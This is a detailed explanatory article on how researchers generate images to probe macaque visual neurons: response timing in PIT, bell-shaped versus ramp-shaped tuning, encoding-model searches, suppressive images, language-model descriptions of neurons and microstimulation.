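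These P values appear to be uncorrected. Twenty tests at the 5 per cent level produce one false positive on average when there is no real effect, so Wang and Ponce also applied a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results that pass. Under the usual version of this correction, the smallest of 20 P values passes on its own only if it is 0.0025 or less, and the limit rises to 0.005 for the second smallest, 0.0075 for the third, and so on. If the four bins above are the only ones with P values below 0.05, none passes. Wider bins mean fewer tests and a more lenient limit, and Wang and Ponce report consistent results with bins of up to 50 milliseconds. The evidence for a general shift is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular 10-millisecond bin.

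Wang and Ponce also corrected the round-by-round comparison behind the texture and object leads, and their plots mark the rounds in which the difference passed the corrected test. The text doesn't give the number of these rounds in each time bin, so 90 and 110 milliseconds are best read as approximate boundaries.

### Similar time courses and similar images

If a site responds to the same feature in both images, its two time courses might also be alike. Wang and Ponce measured the mismatch between them as the total area between the curves:

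d = ∫ |r<sub>texture</sub>(t) − r<sub>object</sub>(t)| dt

Across the 87 sessions in which both searches succeeded, sites with a smaller mismatch produced more similar images (r = −0.29, P = 0.006). The mismatch accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in similarity. The difference in mean firing rate did not predict similarity (r = −0.10, P = 0.37). Wang and Ponce conclude that the time course contains information that the mean does not.

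However, the comparison favours the time course. According to the formula in the methods section, the difference in mean rate keeps its sign, so a large texture lead and a large object lead have opposite signs. Both could go with dissimilar images, in which case the two effects would cancel. Recording quality could also produce some of the correlation. Random fluctuations always add to the area between two curves, so noisy sites tend to have a larger mismatch. Noisy sites also guide the image search less well, which would leave their images less alike.

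### Earlier evidence that a response changes as it unfolds

Neuroscientists had known for decades that the first and later spikes of a neuron's response can carry different information. Sugase and colleagues (1999), in *Global and fine information coded by single neurons in the temporal visual cortex*, showed monkeys simple shapes and the faces of monkeys and people. The neurons' early firing distinguished human faces, monkey faces and shapes. Information about a face's identity or expression arrived about 50 milliseconds later.

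The closest precedent for the PIT result is *Dynamic shape synthesis in posterior inferotemporal cortex* (Brincat and Connor, 2006), which studied the same part of the cortex. It found that neurons at first signalled only single parts of a shape, such as one curved stretch of outline, and that information about how several parts fitted together built up over about 60 milliseconds. This fits a shift from local patterns to objects, but the timing is different. Information about single parts was near its maximum at 122 milliseconds, and information about combinations at 184, whereas Wang and Ponce's object images were already ahead at 110. *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Ratan Murty and Arun, 2015) found another change during the response. Neurons were first sensitive to the angle from which the monkey saw an object and later responded to the object's identity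 from any angle.

The most detailed recent evidence is the switch to a face-specific code that Shi and colleagues found in Doris Tsao's group at the University of California, Berkeley. The team recorded from two face patches, regions of the inferotemporal cortex rich in face-selective cells, while three monkeys looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They modelled each cell's response as

r = c · f

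where f is a list of image features from AlexNet and c is the cell's preferred axis, the direction in feature space along which its firing rises. They then recalculated c in 20-millisecond windows, separately for faces and objects. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds the two axes roughly agreed, and both pointed towards face-like features, which is useful for telling a face from anything else. Then the axis for faces changed, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In 62 per cent of cells in the middle face patch, the face axis reversed along the main dimensions of the feature space. Cells also became sensitive to finer features, such as the distance between the eyes. When the researchers trained a program to reconstruct faces from the early responses, it failed completely on the late ones.

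These studies support the idea that a response can change character around 100 milliseconds, but they measured something different from Wang and Ponce. Sugase, Brincat and Tsao's groups examined how firing varied across many stimuli, and so what information it could carry to the rest of the brain. Wang and Ponce compared how strongly sites fired for two collections of images. A site could fire more for objects late in its response without carrying more information about them, and its tuning to any particular feature might not have changed. Shi and colleagues also found that cells outside the face patches usually changed their axes less strongly and less consistently, which matters because Wang and Ponce did not choose their PIT sites for face selectivity.

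### Feedback, local circuits or a simple delay

One possible cause is feedback from areas further along the pathway. The first spikes in PIT would reflect signals arriving from V4, and later spikes would also reflect processing in more advanced areas. Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, argue for a specific kind of feedback. They rearranged the parts of a monkey's face, for example by putting a single eye in the middle, and selected normal and abnormal arrangements that initially excited PIT about equally. Between 60 and 90 milliseconds, 66 per cent of 115 PIT sites fired more for the normal arrangements. Between 100 and 130 milliseconds, only 34 per cent did. Sites at the front of the inferotemporal cortex developed a preference for normal faces and kept it.

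Issa and colleagues explain this as prediction error, in which later areas send back predictions and earlier areas fire more when the image doesn't match them. Applied simply to Wang and Ponce's experiment, this idea seems to imply that responses to objects should weaken relative to textures late in the response, because a well-formed object should be easier to predict. Instead, they strengthened. The conflict is not decisive, since BigGAN searches often end with odd blends of objects, and it is unclear what a later area would predict from a patch of texture.

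The shift could instead come from recurrent connections within PIT, through which neighbouring neurons excite or inhibit one another after the first signals arrive. Shi and colleagues favour this explanation for face cells. Of the two face patches they studied, the one further forward switched later, so its feedback can't have caused the earlier switch in the other, although feedback from elsewhere remains possible. In their network model, lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, was enough to reverse a cell's axis. Issa and colleagues had found that models with lateral inhibition could not reproduce the results of their own experiments, so the two groups disagree about how much local circuits can explain, though their experiments differed.

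*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a study of human brain activity, found that the effects of recurrent processing first appear 100–120 milliseconds after an image is shown. This is close to when PIT responses shift, but the study could not distinguish local recurrence from feedback, so timing alone doesn't settle what causes the shift.

The simplest explanation is that PIT responds to the object images a little later. Suppose the two responses are identical except that the object response lags by a short time δ. Then

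r<sub>texture</sub>(t) − r<sub>object</sub>(t) = r<sub>texture</sub>(t) − r<sub>texture</sub>(t − δ) ≈ δ r′<sub>texture</sub>(t)

where r′ is the slope of the time course. The difference is positive while the response is rising and negative while it is falling. A pure delay would therefore put textures ahead at first and objects ahead after the peak, without any change in what the site responds to. In the PIT site that produced the brown surface and the bird, the response to the object images did peak later.

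Responses to object images might take longer because the images are more complex, but a difference in contrast could also cause a delay. DeePSim images gain contrast as the search lengthens their codes, and visual neurons generally respond sooner to images with higher contrast. Wang and Ponce compared the two responses at fixed times after each image appeared, which doesn't correct for a delay. A delay would less easily explain a stronger response to object images that continued after the response had levelled off.

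Shi and colleagues went further in ruling out simple explanations for the switch in face cells, including adaptation, the decline in firing after a strong initial response. Pictures of animal bodies without visible faces excited the cells more than some faces did but didn't trigger the switch. Some degraded faces triggered it even though they excited the cells only weakly. Similar tests in PIT would show whether the shift depends on an image containing an object or only on how strongly and quickly the image excites the site.

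### Experiments that could separate the causes

Wang and Ponce did not manipulate feedback, local connections or processing speed, so they can't identify the cause of the shift from their data. Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by temporarily silencing areas further forward while recording in PIT, and by matching the images for contrast and lining up the two time courses to remove any delay.

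| Main cause | Late object lead with forward areas silenced | Late object lead after removing the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from forward areas | Shrinks or disappears | Remains |
| Recurrent connections within PIT | Remains | Remains |
| Slower response to object images | Remains | Disappears |

The silencing experiment is feasible. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, researchers silenced the perirhinal cortex, a memory-related area, while recording from a face patch that receives strong feedback from it. They were testing whether this feedback caused the patch's distinctive late responses to familiar faces. For PIT, researchers would have to choose which of several forward areas to silence, and a negative result for one would not rule out the others.

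Scoring early and late firing separately would test more directly whether PIT sites respond to different things at different times. Wang and Ponce's searches scored images by average firing, so the object images gained their late lead without being selected for late firing in particular, and nobody knows which images would excite these sites most in either part of the response. Researchers could run both generators twice for each site, once scoring only the firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds and once only the firing after 110. The early and late searches should end with consistently different images if the site's tuning changes, and with similar ones if the object response is merely delayed. The early score would be noisy, because a site firing at 40 spikes per second produces only 1.6 spikes in 40 milliseconds, so researchers would need to show each image several times.

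None of these experiments would show what the monkey sees. John writes that the shift suggests object perception "unfolds over time instead of being hardwired from the start", but Wang and Ponce's monkeys reported nothing about the images, and a hardwired circuit can also take time to respond. According to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, Tsao's team plans to examine the link to perception for faces by showing subjects partial faces and face-like objects and asking what they see.

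## How firing changes around the preferred image

A successful search finds an image that strongly excites the site, but one image can't show how the firing rate changes as the image changes. Neuroscientists describe this with a tuning curve, which plots firing rate as an image varies along one dimension, such as the angle of a line. A bell-shaped curve means the neuron has a best value and fires less on either side of it. If the curve is a ramp, firing keeps rising to the end of the tested range, and the "preferred image" is only the most extreme one shown.

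Orientation tuning in V1 is the textbook example of a bell-shaped tuning curve, but studies of face cells have mostly found ramp-shaped curves. Wang and Ponce found both shapes around the images from their BigGAN searches, and argue that the shape depends on how close the search came to a peak in the neuron's firing.

### Ramps in face cells

Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, showed monkeys cartoon faces with 19 adjustable features, including the width of the face and the distance between the eyes. Each feature had 11 possible values, and all 19 features changed at random every 117 milliseconds. Of 272 cells in the middle face patch, 90 per cent responded to changes in at least one feature, and these cells responded to about three on average. Some 62 per cent of the tuning curves peaked at one of the two extreme values, compared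 with the 18 per cent expected if peaks fell at random. Two-thirds of those curves had their lowest point at the opposite extreme, and on average they were almost straight lines.

A wider range might have revealed a peak, but some features could hardly be varied further. The eyes already went from nearly merging to touching the edges of the face, and the most extreme face shapes were beyond those of any living primate.

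Freiwald and colleagues concluded that when a cell's tuning is ramp-shaped, a low firing rate is as informative about a feature as a high one. In an image search, then, a single best image leaves out much of what such a cell signals.

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, tested the idea with 2,000 realistic faces, each described by 50 numbers for its shape and appearance. They compared two models of a cell's response r to a face x:

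axis model: r = g(a · x)

exemplar model: r = g(‖x − e‖)

Here a is the cell's preferred axis, e is its ideal face, and g is a curve fitted to the data. In the axis model, firing changes along a and stays constant at right angles to it. In the exemplar model, firing depends only on the distance from e, so it normally falls in every direction away from that face. Across 32 cells, the axis model accounted for an average of 56.9 per cent of the variation in responses and the exemplar model for 41.7 per cent.

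For 22 cells, Chang and Tsao then generated new faces that varied along the cell's preferred axis and a second axis at right angles to it. Firing varied only 8.5 per cent as much along the second axis as along the first, so faces that looked very different could produce the same response. According to Cao and colleagues (2025), other groups have since reported axis coding in people too, based on brain scans.

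### Tuning curves as slices of a landscape

Wang and Ponce came to nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2022 study of V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex. They started with the idea that every classic tuning curve is a slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. They used images from DeePSim searches, which they call prototypes, as reference points and recorded how firing changed across two-dimensional surfaces around them. The bell-shaped peaks fitted a radial basis function, in which the response depends only on the distance from a central point. They concluded that visual neurons are better understood as signalling how far an image is from a prototype.

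This has the same form as the exemplar model that had done worse for face cells, but the two experiments sampled different parts of the landscape. Chang and Tsao varied faces around an average face, regardless of how the cell responded to it, while Wang and Ponce started from an image that already excited the neuron strongly. For the 2026 article, they repeated the test in BigGAN's latent space, where the search did not always succeed.

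### Stepping away from the final BigGAN image

After a BigGAN search, Wang and Ponce averaged the codes from the last round to get a central code, z*. They then moved away from it in a straight line and measured

r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

where v is a direction in latent space, α is the distance moved along it, G is BigGAN and f is the site's average response. Each choice of v gives one tuning curve.

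To avoid directions that barely change the picture, Wang and Ponce calculated the same kind of table, H, as in their 2021 study of latent spaces. It is called a Hessian because its entries are second derivatives:

H<sub>ij</sub> = ∂<sup>2</sup>D(G(z*), G(z* + δ)) / ∂δ<sub>i</sub>∂δ<sub>j</sub>, at δ = 0

D measures the difference between two images, and δ is a small change to the code. When the two images are identical, D is at its minimum of zero, so its first derivatives are also zero. The second derivatives then determine how quickly D grows with δ.

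The researchers took separate tables for the class numbers and the noise vector in BigGAN's code and chose up to ten eigenvectors from each. This gave 10 to 20 directions at right angles to one another.

To make the curves comparable, they set the step sizes with LPIPS, the measure of visual similarity. If the image changes at a hundredth of the rate in one direction as in another, the step in that direction has to be about ten times as long to produce the same small difference. This rule becomes inaccurate for larger changes, so they found each step by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the image differed from the central one by the right amount.

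Each direction had nine images: the central one and four on either side at LPIPS distances of 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.40. Wang and Ponce left out 0.08 because the change was too subtle. The methods section gives one of the distances as −0.36, but the published plots use −0.32, which also fits the reported averages better.

LPIPS relies on features from AlexNet, so equal steps in LPIPS distance may not be equal for a monkey's visual system. This could make a bell look wider or a ramp look steeper, but it could not turn one into the other, because stretching the horizontal axis doesn't change the order of the points.

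The monkeys saw each image five to seven times, except the central image, which they saw much more often because it belonged to every direction. In 37 sessions it appeared more than 50 times. Only three recording channels showed a significant trend in their response to it, all slightly upward, so repetition did not noticeably weaken the response.

### Bells after successful searches

Wang and Ponce ran 55 of these experiments in monkeys A to D. They tested whether firing differed significantly among the nine images in each direction (P < 0.01), then used fitted curves to classify the shapes. A bell had a single peak anywhere inside the range, and a ramp rose or fell across the whole range.

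| | After successful searches | After unsuccessful searches |
|---|---|---|
| Directions tested | 660 | 436 |
| Directions that changed firing | 342 (52%) | 103 (24%) |
| Bells among these | 178 (52%) | 26 (25%) |
| Ramps among these | 41 (12%) | 37 (36%) |
| Neither | 123 (36%) | 40 (39%) |

The two groups add up to 1,096 directions, but the article's text gives a total of 1,088. The discrepancy is too small to affect the result.

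The clearest difference between successful and unsuccessful searches is in bells, which fell from 27 to 6 per cent of all directions tested when the search failed. Ramps rose only from 6 to 8 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The apparent threefold rise in ramps is largely due to leaving out directions that didn't change firing.

The positions of the peaks give similar evidence. These are the numbers of curves that had their highest average response at each distance, as Wang and Ponce plot them:

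| Distance from the central image | After successful searches | After unsuccessful searches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 9 | 8 |
| −0.32 | 17 | 16 |
| −0.24 | 40 | 15 |
| −0.16 | 53 | 12 |
| 0 | 86 | 7 |
| 0.16 | 53 | 13 |
| 0.24 | 41 | 12 |
| 0.32 | 25 | 9 |
| 0.40 | 18 | 11 |

After successful searches, the peaks clustered around the central image. These peaks came from new measurements, not the noisy scores that had guided the search, so the search had evidently come close to a real maximum in many directions. After unsuccessful searches, the peaks were on average 0.253 from the centre, almost exactly the 0.249 expected if all nine positions were equally likely.

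Only 19 of the 103 curves from the unsuccessful searches peaked at an end of the range (18 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in face cells). There should have been more if the searches had mostly stopped on long slopes. Wang and Ponce nevertheless classified 37 curves as ramps, so at least 18 ramps had their highest measured average somewhere other than an end. This was possible because they classified the curves using smooth fits, while the peak positions came from the measured averages. Noise could easily cause the mismatch, since most images were shown five to seven times, but it makes these ramps less convincing than those in face cells.

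Poor signals could also explain some of the difference between the groups. A site with noisy or weak responses is more likely to fail in the search and to produce flat or irregular tuning curves afterwards, wherever its peak is. A better comparison would test the same site twice, starting from an image halfway through a successful search and then from the final image. If distance from the peak determines the shape, the tuning curves should be ramps at the halfway point and bells at the end.

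### How one peak can look like a ramp

A simple calculation shows why Wang and Ponce's explanation is plausible. Suppose a made-up site fires at up to 100 spikes per second above its background rate, and that its tuning along one direction is a bell with a width, or standard deviation, of 0.2:

r(d) = 100 exp(−(d − p)<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 0.2<sup>2</sup>))

Here d is the distance from the central image and p is the position of the peak. The nine images would give these firing rates, in spikes per second, for two positions of the peak:

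| Distance d | Peak at 0 | Peak at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 14 | 0 |
| −0.32 | 28 | 0 |
| −0.24 | 49 | 0 |
| −0.16 | 73 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.16 | 73 | 9 |
| 0.24 | 49 | 20 |
| 0.32 | 28 | 38 |
| 0.40 | 14 | 61 |

The values in the middle column form a bell curve. Those in the right-hand column rise to the edge of the range, so they don't show that firing would peak at 0.6 and then fall. Both columns reflect the same tuning at the site, measured from different starting points. With a wider bell, the rise could look much more like the straight ramps that Freiwald and colleagues found.

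The same kind of neuron could therefore produce a ramp-shaped tuning curve in one study and a bell-shaped one in another. An experiment that starts from an ordinary image will often sample a slope of the neuron's response, while one that starts from an image found by a successful search should sample a peak.

### Why this does not settle the question for face cells

The same explanation could apply to face cells if their peaks lie beyond the faces researchers have shown. Chang and Tsao's comparison does not fully rule this out, because when they fitted the exemplar model, they did not allow the ideal face to be more than twice as far from the average as a typical real face. A peak further out would have counted against the model.

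But a distant peak also has to explain why firing barely changes at right angles to the preferred axis. If the peak is a round hill at distance p along that axis, and y is the distance to one side, then

r(x, y) ∝ exp(−(x − p)<sup>2</sup> / 2s<sup>2</sup>) × exp(−y<sup>2</sup> / 2s<sup>2</sup>)

where s is the width of the hill. The second factor doesn't contain p, so moving the peak away leaves the sideways curve as a bell of the same width. With the width of 0.2 from the example above, a sideways step of 0.2 would reduce firing by 39 per cent, even far down the slope. The hill would produce a ramp in one direction and bells in the directions at right angles to it, whereas Chang and Tsao found nearly flat curves there.

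A much wider hill could produce flatter curves, but its peak would have to be very far away. On the scale that Chang and Tsao used for the preferred axis, the range from −1 to 1 covers 98 per cent of their faces. Suppose firing rises about sevenfold across that range. With a round hill that peaks at 2, a sideways step of 1 would reduce firing by 22 per cent. For the drop to be only 5 per cent, the peak would have to be at about 9, so far beyond the tested faces that the cell would behave much like one with no peak. The peak could be closer if the hill were a ridge, narrow along the preferred axis and very wide in other directions, but such a cell would not signal distance from a prototype in the simple sense of the 2022 study.

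Bells in BigGAN's latent space don't rule out axis coding either. A straight line through the latent space usually traces a curved path through the features of the images. If that path turns at a constant distance from the origin of the feature space, a cell that follows the axis model with a straight-line g responds as

r = a · x = ‖a‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the image's features and the preferred axis. This response is highest at θ = 0 and falls on both sides, so it looks like a bell although the cell's response is a perfect ramp along its axis.

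A direct test would need to use both methods on the same face cells. Researchers could find each cell's preferred axis with ordinary faces, run an image search, and then measure the cell's firing along that axis well beyond realistic faces. If firing fell while the image still looked like a face, that would favour a peak, whereas a continued rise would favour a ramp, at least within the range of recognisable faces. Little is known about responses that far out, and *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* (2023), a study of human brain activity, describes the representation of faces distant from the average as an open question.

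## Other experiments that make images to order for neurons

Wang and Ponce searched for images while the monkey watched, so every image they tried took some of the animal's time. The main alternative is to search using a computer model of the neuron. Researchers record a neuron's responses to many ordinary images and fit an encoding model, which predicts the neuron's firing rate for any image. They use the model to design an image that should excite the neuron strongly, then show it to the animal to check the prediction.

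### Searching on a model of the neuron

Many encoding models start with a network that can already recognise objects. The network converts an image x into a list of features φ(x), and the predicted firing rate p(x) is a weighted sum of them:

p(x) = b + w · φ(x)

Researchers choose b and the weights w to fit the recorded responses. There are often more features than images, so many sets of weights would fit the recordings perfectly and still predict new responses badly. A common remedy is ridge regression, which minimises

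Σ<sub>k</sub> (r<sub>k</sub> − p(x<sub>k</sub>))<sup>2</sup> + λ‖w‖<sup>2</sup>

Here r<sub>k</sub> is the recorded response to image k, and λ sets the penalty for large weights.

Unlike a live search, a program working on the model can follow the gradient. It starts with noise and repeatedly adjusts the picture's pixels in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

x<sub>new</sub> = x + η∇p(x)

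where η is the step size. Thousands of these steps take no time from the animal.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT used this approach to control V4 neurons in 2019. Williams reports in *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons* that their article came out in *Science* on 2 May, the same day *Cell* published the live search by Ponce and colleagues. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* explains that the MIT team began with a network trained on more than a million images. They showed the same pictures to the network and the animals, then compared the responses to match each recorded neuron to a node in the network. The resulting maps each covered 5 to 40 of V4's millions of neurons.

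In a test they called "stretching", the researchers tried to drive one neuron's activity beyond its usual range. On average, the synthetic images produced about 40 per cent more activity than natural images like those in the network's training set. In a harder test, the researchers tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and they succeeded with most of the neurons they tested. The team called the target "one hot neuron", according to the McGovern Institute's *Algorithms of intelligence* (2019), and the image that activated it looked like a random group of pixels.

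An image made for the harder test is not the neuron's preferred image. In its simplest form, the program would look for the highest value of

p<sub>target</sub>(x) − c p<sub>neighbours</sub>(x)

where the second term is the neighbours' average predicted rate and c sets how much it counts. Neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things. The best image by this measure therefore has to leave out much of what the target shares with its neighbours, even if those features excite it.

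The model was much less reliable for its own creations than for ordinary pictures. Its predictions were about 54 per cent accurate for synthetic images, compared with nearly 90 per cent for natural ones. Part of the reason is that synthetic images differ from anything used to fit the model. The search also seeks out the model's mistakes. If the prediction is the true response plus an error,

p(x) = f(x) + e(x)

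then the image with the highest prediction tends to have a large positive error as well as a high true response. Suppose two images would both make a neuron fire at 50 spikes per second, but the model predicts 70 for one and 30 for the other. The program will choose the first and promise 20 spikes per second that never come. Bashivan and colleagues hoped to correct such errors by refitting the model to the responses to the synthetic images, but they did not do so in that study.

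### What each method relies on

The model's main advantage is the number of images and neurons it can cover. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million photographs through models of 205 V4 neurons. Showing a monkey that many photographs at Wang and Ponce's rate of four a second would take 83 hours, even without breaks. Separate live searches for 205 neurons, at 20 to 40 minutes each, would take 68 to 137 hours.

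The model saves effort only after the researchers have recorded responses to thousands of images, which they need to fit it well. If they test its images on another day, they also have to find the same neurons again. A live search needs no earlier recordings except those used to map the receptive field, and it ends with an image that the neuron has already responded to. For a single site, a live search may well take less work overall.

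A live search also makes no assumption about how the neuron works. It scores each image by the neuron's actual firing, though noise can distort the scores. An encoding model, by contrast, can predict ordinary responses well for the wrong reasons. The conference summary *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) reports that models with equal scores sometimes rely on different or spurious features. Showing the synthetic images to the animal is therefore an essential part of the method.

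The live search depends more heavily on its image generator, as the contrast between DeePSim and BigGAN shows. A program that adjusts pixels directly can work without a generator, but it still has biases. It can only respond to features that the recognition network extracts, and without further restrictions it tends to fill the picture with fine noise. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, reduced this noise by randomly altering the image between steps and by adjusting its wave patterns instead of its separate pixels. Such choices also affect the final picture. If a live search and an encoding model produced the same feature for one neuron, this would be stronger evidence than either result alone, because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons.

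### Images that make a neuron fire less

Most searches look for the image that excites a neuron most. For many neurons, this reveals only one end of their range. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, investigated the other end in V4. They first measured the skewness of each neuron's responses to natural images:

κ = mean of (r − m)<sup>3</sup> / s<sup>3</sup>

where r is the response to an image, m is the average response and s is the standard deviation. A neuron that barely responds to most images but fires strongly for a few has one long tail of high responses, and its skewness is around 2 or more. If some images lower the firing rate about as much as others raise it, the skewness is close to zero.

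The median for 219 V4 neurons was 0.87. In public recordings from other laboratories, the medians were 0.41 in V4, 1.17 in V1 and 0.69 in the inferotemporal cortex. Units in a middle layer of the recognition network ResNet-50 had a median of 2.06.

Low skewness doesn't prove that any image suppresses a neuron, because a symmetrical spread of responses has a skewness of zero even if all of them are above the resting rate. Gondur and colleagues therefore tested suppression directly. They trained encoding models on V4 recordings, ran 500,000 photographs through each model, and picked the ten with the highest predictions ("preferred") and the ten with the lowest ("anti-preferred"). They showed these photographs to the monkey in a later session. A typical neuron's response to the preferred photographs was higher than 98.5 per cent of its responses to random ones, while its response to the anti-preferred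 photographs was higher than only 5.5 per cent.

Neurons fired less during the anti-preferred photographs than during the blank grey screen that followed them, which suggests that a blank screen is not the image that excites a neuron least. This comparison would exaggerate the effect if neurons rebound after being suppressed, although an example neuron also dipped below its baseline. The models' synthetic anti-preferred images were as varied and specific as the preferred ones.

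A neuron that is almost silent at rest can't signal much by firing less. Lad and colleagues used a skewness below 2 as a rough cut-off for graded responses, and 166 of their 205 V4 neurons and 343 of their 438 V1 neurons met it. The photographs that excited such a neuron least were about as similar to one another as those that excited it most. In V1, the least exciting photographs could differ from the most exciting ones in texture and line spacing as well as orientation. In V4, they often contained a different arrangement of contours or colours. Neurons tended to fire more for photographs that were more like the exciting ones and less like the suppressing ones. Neurons in the visual cortex of mice behave similarly.

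A made-up neuron shows what a search for the highest rate would miss. Suppose it fires at

r = 20 + 30P − 15S

spikes per second, where P and S are the amounts of an exciting and a suppressing feature, each from 0 to 1.

| Image | Firing rate (spikes per second) |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 20 |
| Exciting feature only | 50 |
| Suppressing feature only | 5 |
| Both features | 35 |

The search would end with an image that contains the exciting feature and lacks the suppressing one. Nobody could tell from this image that the suppressing feature mattered, because the image would also lack thousands of other features. In an ordinary set of photographs, an image with both features would look like a mediocre example of the exciting feature.

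Gondur and colleagues also found that knowing which feature excites a neuron gives little information about which one suppresses it, and vice versa, so researchers have to look for both. When they trained new models to imitate their V4 models, using both preferred and anti-preferred images gave better predictions for other photographs than using preferred images alone. People who tried to predict V4 neurons' tuning from example images also used the anti-preferred ones, but they didn't for units of an artificial network.

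Even two images may be too few. For the simplest model of a visual neuron, r = g(w · x), where g is a rising curve, the gradient is

∇r = g′(w · x) w

The image x affects the length of this gradient but not its direction, so the same small change to the image always raises firing most efficiently. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (2022) tested this in the retina, where processing is simpler than in the cortex, and found that the most effective change could depend systematically on the starting image. The paper concluded that a single most exciting stimulus cannot sum up how such a neuron processes a scene. The final image from a search gives little information about how the neuron would respond to a change in a very different image.

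### Describing a neuron in words

If a neuron's preferred images have something in common, a person or a language model might be able to say what it is. In work released in May 2026, Lad and colleagues automated this and tested the resulting descriptions on encoding models, which they call "digital twins" of the neurons:

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs and picks out the 15 most exciting. For neurons with graded responses, it also picks out the 15 least exciting.
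2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that can process images and text, writes a detailed caption for each photograph. A language model then condenses each set of captions into a short hypothesis about what raises or lowers the neuron's firing.
3. Gemini turns the hypothesis into several prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 makes new pictures from them.
4. A program rotates, resizes and shifts the pictures to suit the neuron's receptive field, and the twin predicts the responses.

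For one V4 neuron, the hypothesis was that it responded to a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye. The descriptions for V1 neurons mostly mentioned the orientation and spacing of lines. As a control, Lad and colleagues rotated, resized and shifted random photographs in the same way.

| Goal, compared with natural photographs | Area | Pictures made from descriptions | Random photographs |
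|---|---|---|---|
| Raise firing into the top 5% | V4 | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
| Raise firing into the top 5% | V1 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| Raise firing into the top 1% | V4 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| Raise firing into the top 1% | V1 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| Lower firing into the bottom 5% | V4 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| Lower firing into the bottom 5% | V1 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions contain information about the neurons, since adjusting the position of random photographs rarely had the same effect. They worked worst for suppressing neurons in V1, perhaps because it is hard to specify an exact angle or line spacing in everyday language.

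The success rates are easy to misread because a neuron counts as a success if the best of its generated pictures reached the target, and the others could have done much worse. The target is also fairly broad, since the top 5 per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, whereas the description came from the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching this range is easier than matching the original 15.

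A more serious limitation is that no monkey saw the new pictures. The twin used to choose the photographs was also used to test the descriptions. If it wrongly responded to some feature, Gemini could describe that feature accurately and the description would still pass. The sample also leaves out neurons whose responses the twins predicted poorly, including almost half of those recorded in V4.

The test can't show that every part of a description is necessary either. A generated eye comes with skin, eyelashes and shiny highlights, any of which might excite the neuron, so a caption can be another misleading label like "cat neuron". One way to check would be to remove phrases one at a time and see which omissions lower the response.

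Lad and colleagues treat the V1 results as a check on their method, because the method rediscovered V1's tuning for oriented lines without any instructions about neuroscience. However, Gemini's training data very probably included textbook accounts of V1, so the results don't fully show how the method would perform in a brain area nobody has described.

### Human brain scans and video

Related methods can target areas of the human brain using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Its smallest unit, a voxel, covers very many neurons. Shinkle and Lescroart fitted models to scans of people watching films, then made images for single voxels and for five whole regions. In new scans of two people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person but in only one for the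 other. Images based on the average of four people also had significant effects in three regions when four other people saw them. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two-second videos. Its program treats parts of a text prompt as genes, breeds prompts over successive generations, and keeps those whose videos should most excite a chosen region. The results included faces for a face-selective region and social interactions for part of the superior temporal sulcus. All the scores came from an encoding model, and the team did not test the videos in new scans.

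### What drives a neuron and what an animal sees

None of these experiments shows what the preferred features contribute to sight. A neuron that fires most for a curved edge may help the animal see curved edges, but cells further along the pathway might use its signal for something else or largely ignore it. If r(x) is the list of firing rates that an image x produces across the visual cortex, and S is the process that turns those rates into perception, then the animal perceives

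S(r(x))

An image search measures how one entry in r depends on x. To learn about S, researchers have to change the firing without changing the image, for example by stimulating neurons directly, and then measure how the animal's behaviour changes.

In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) used electric currents to activate small clusters of neurons in monkeys as they judged whether noisy images showed faces. The stimulation influenced the monkeys' choices. This linked the neurons' activity to a perceptual decision, but a choice between two categories reveals little about what the monkeys saw.

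People can describe what they see when their brain is stimulated. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of a 26-year-old epilepsy patient with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Stimulating a face-selective region made the patient see faces on top of whatever object was in view, and stimulating colour-selective sites produced rainbows. What neurons in these regions prefer seems related to what their activity adds to perception. But surface electrodes affect large groups of cells, so the case provides little information about the detailed preferences that image searches reveal.

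### Images that monkeys mistake for stimulation

Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, searched for images that resemble what a monkey sees when its neurons are stimulated. They relied on monkeys confusing stimulation with a picture, since monkeys can't describe what it looks like. They made neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques sensitive to light and implanted small arrays of LEDs over them. Each LED activated about a cubic millimetre of tissue.

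In every trial, a monkey looked at a picture for 400 milliseconds. The picture changed for 150 milliseconds, then changed back. In half the trials, an LED lit up during the change. The monkey reported with an eye movement whether it had been stimulated, and earned a reward only if it was right.

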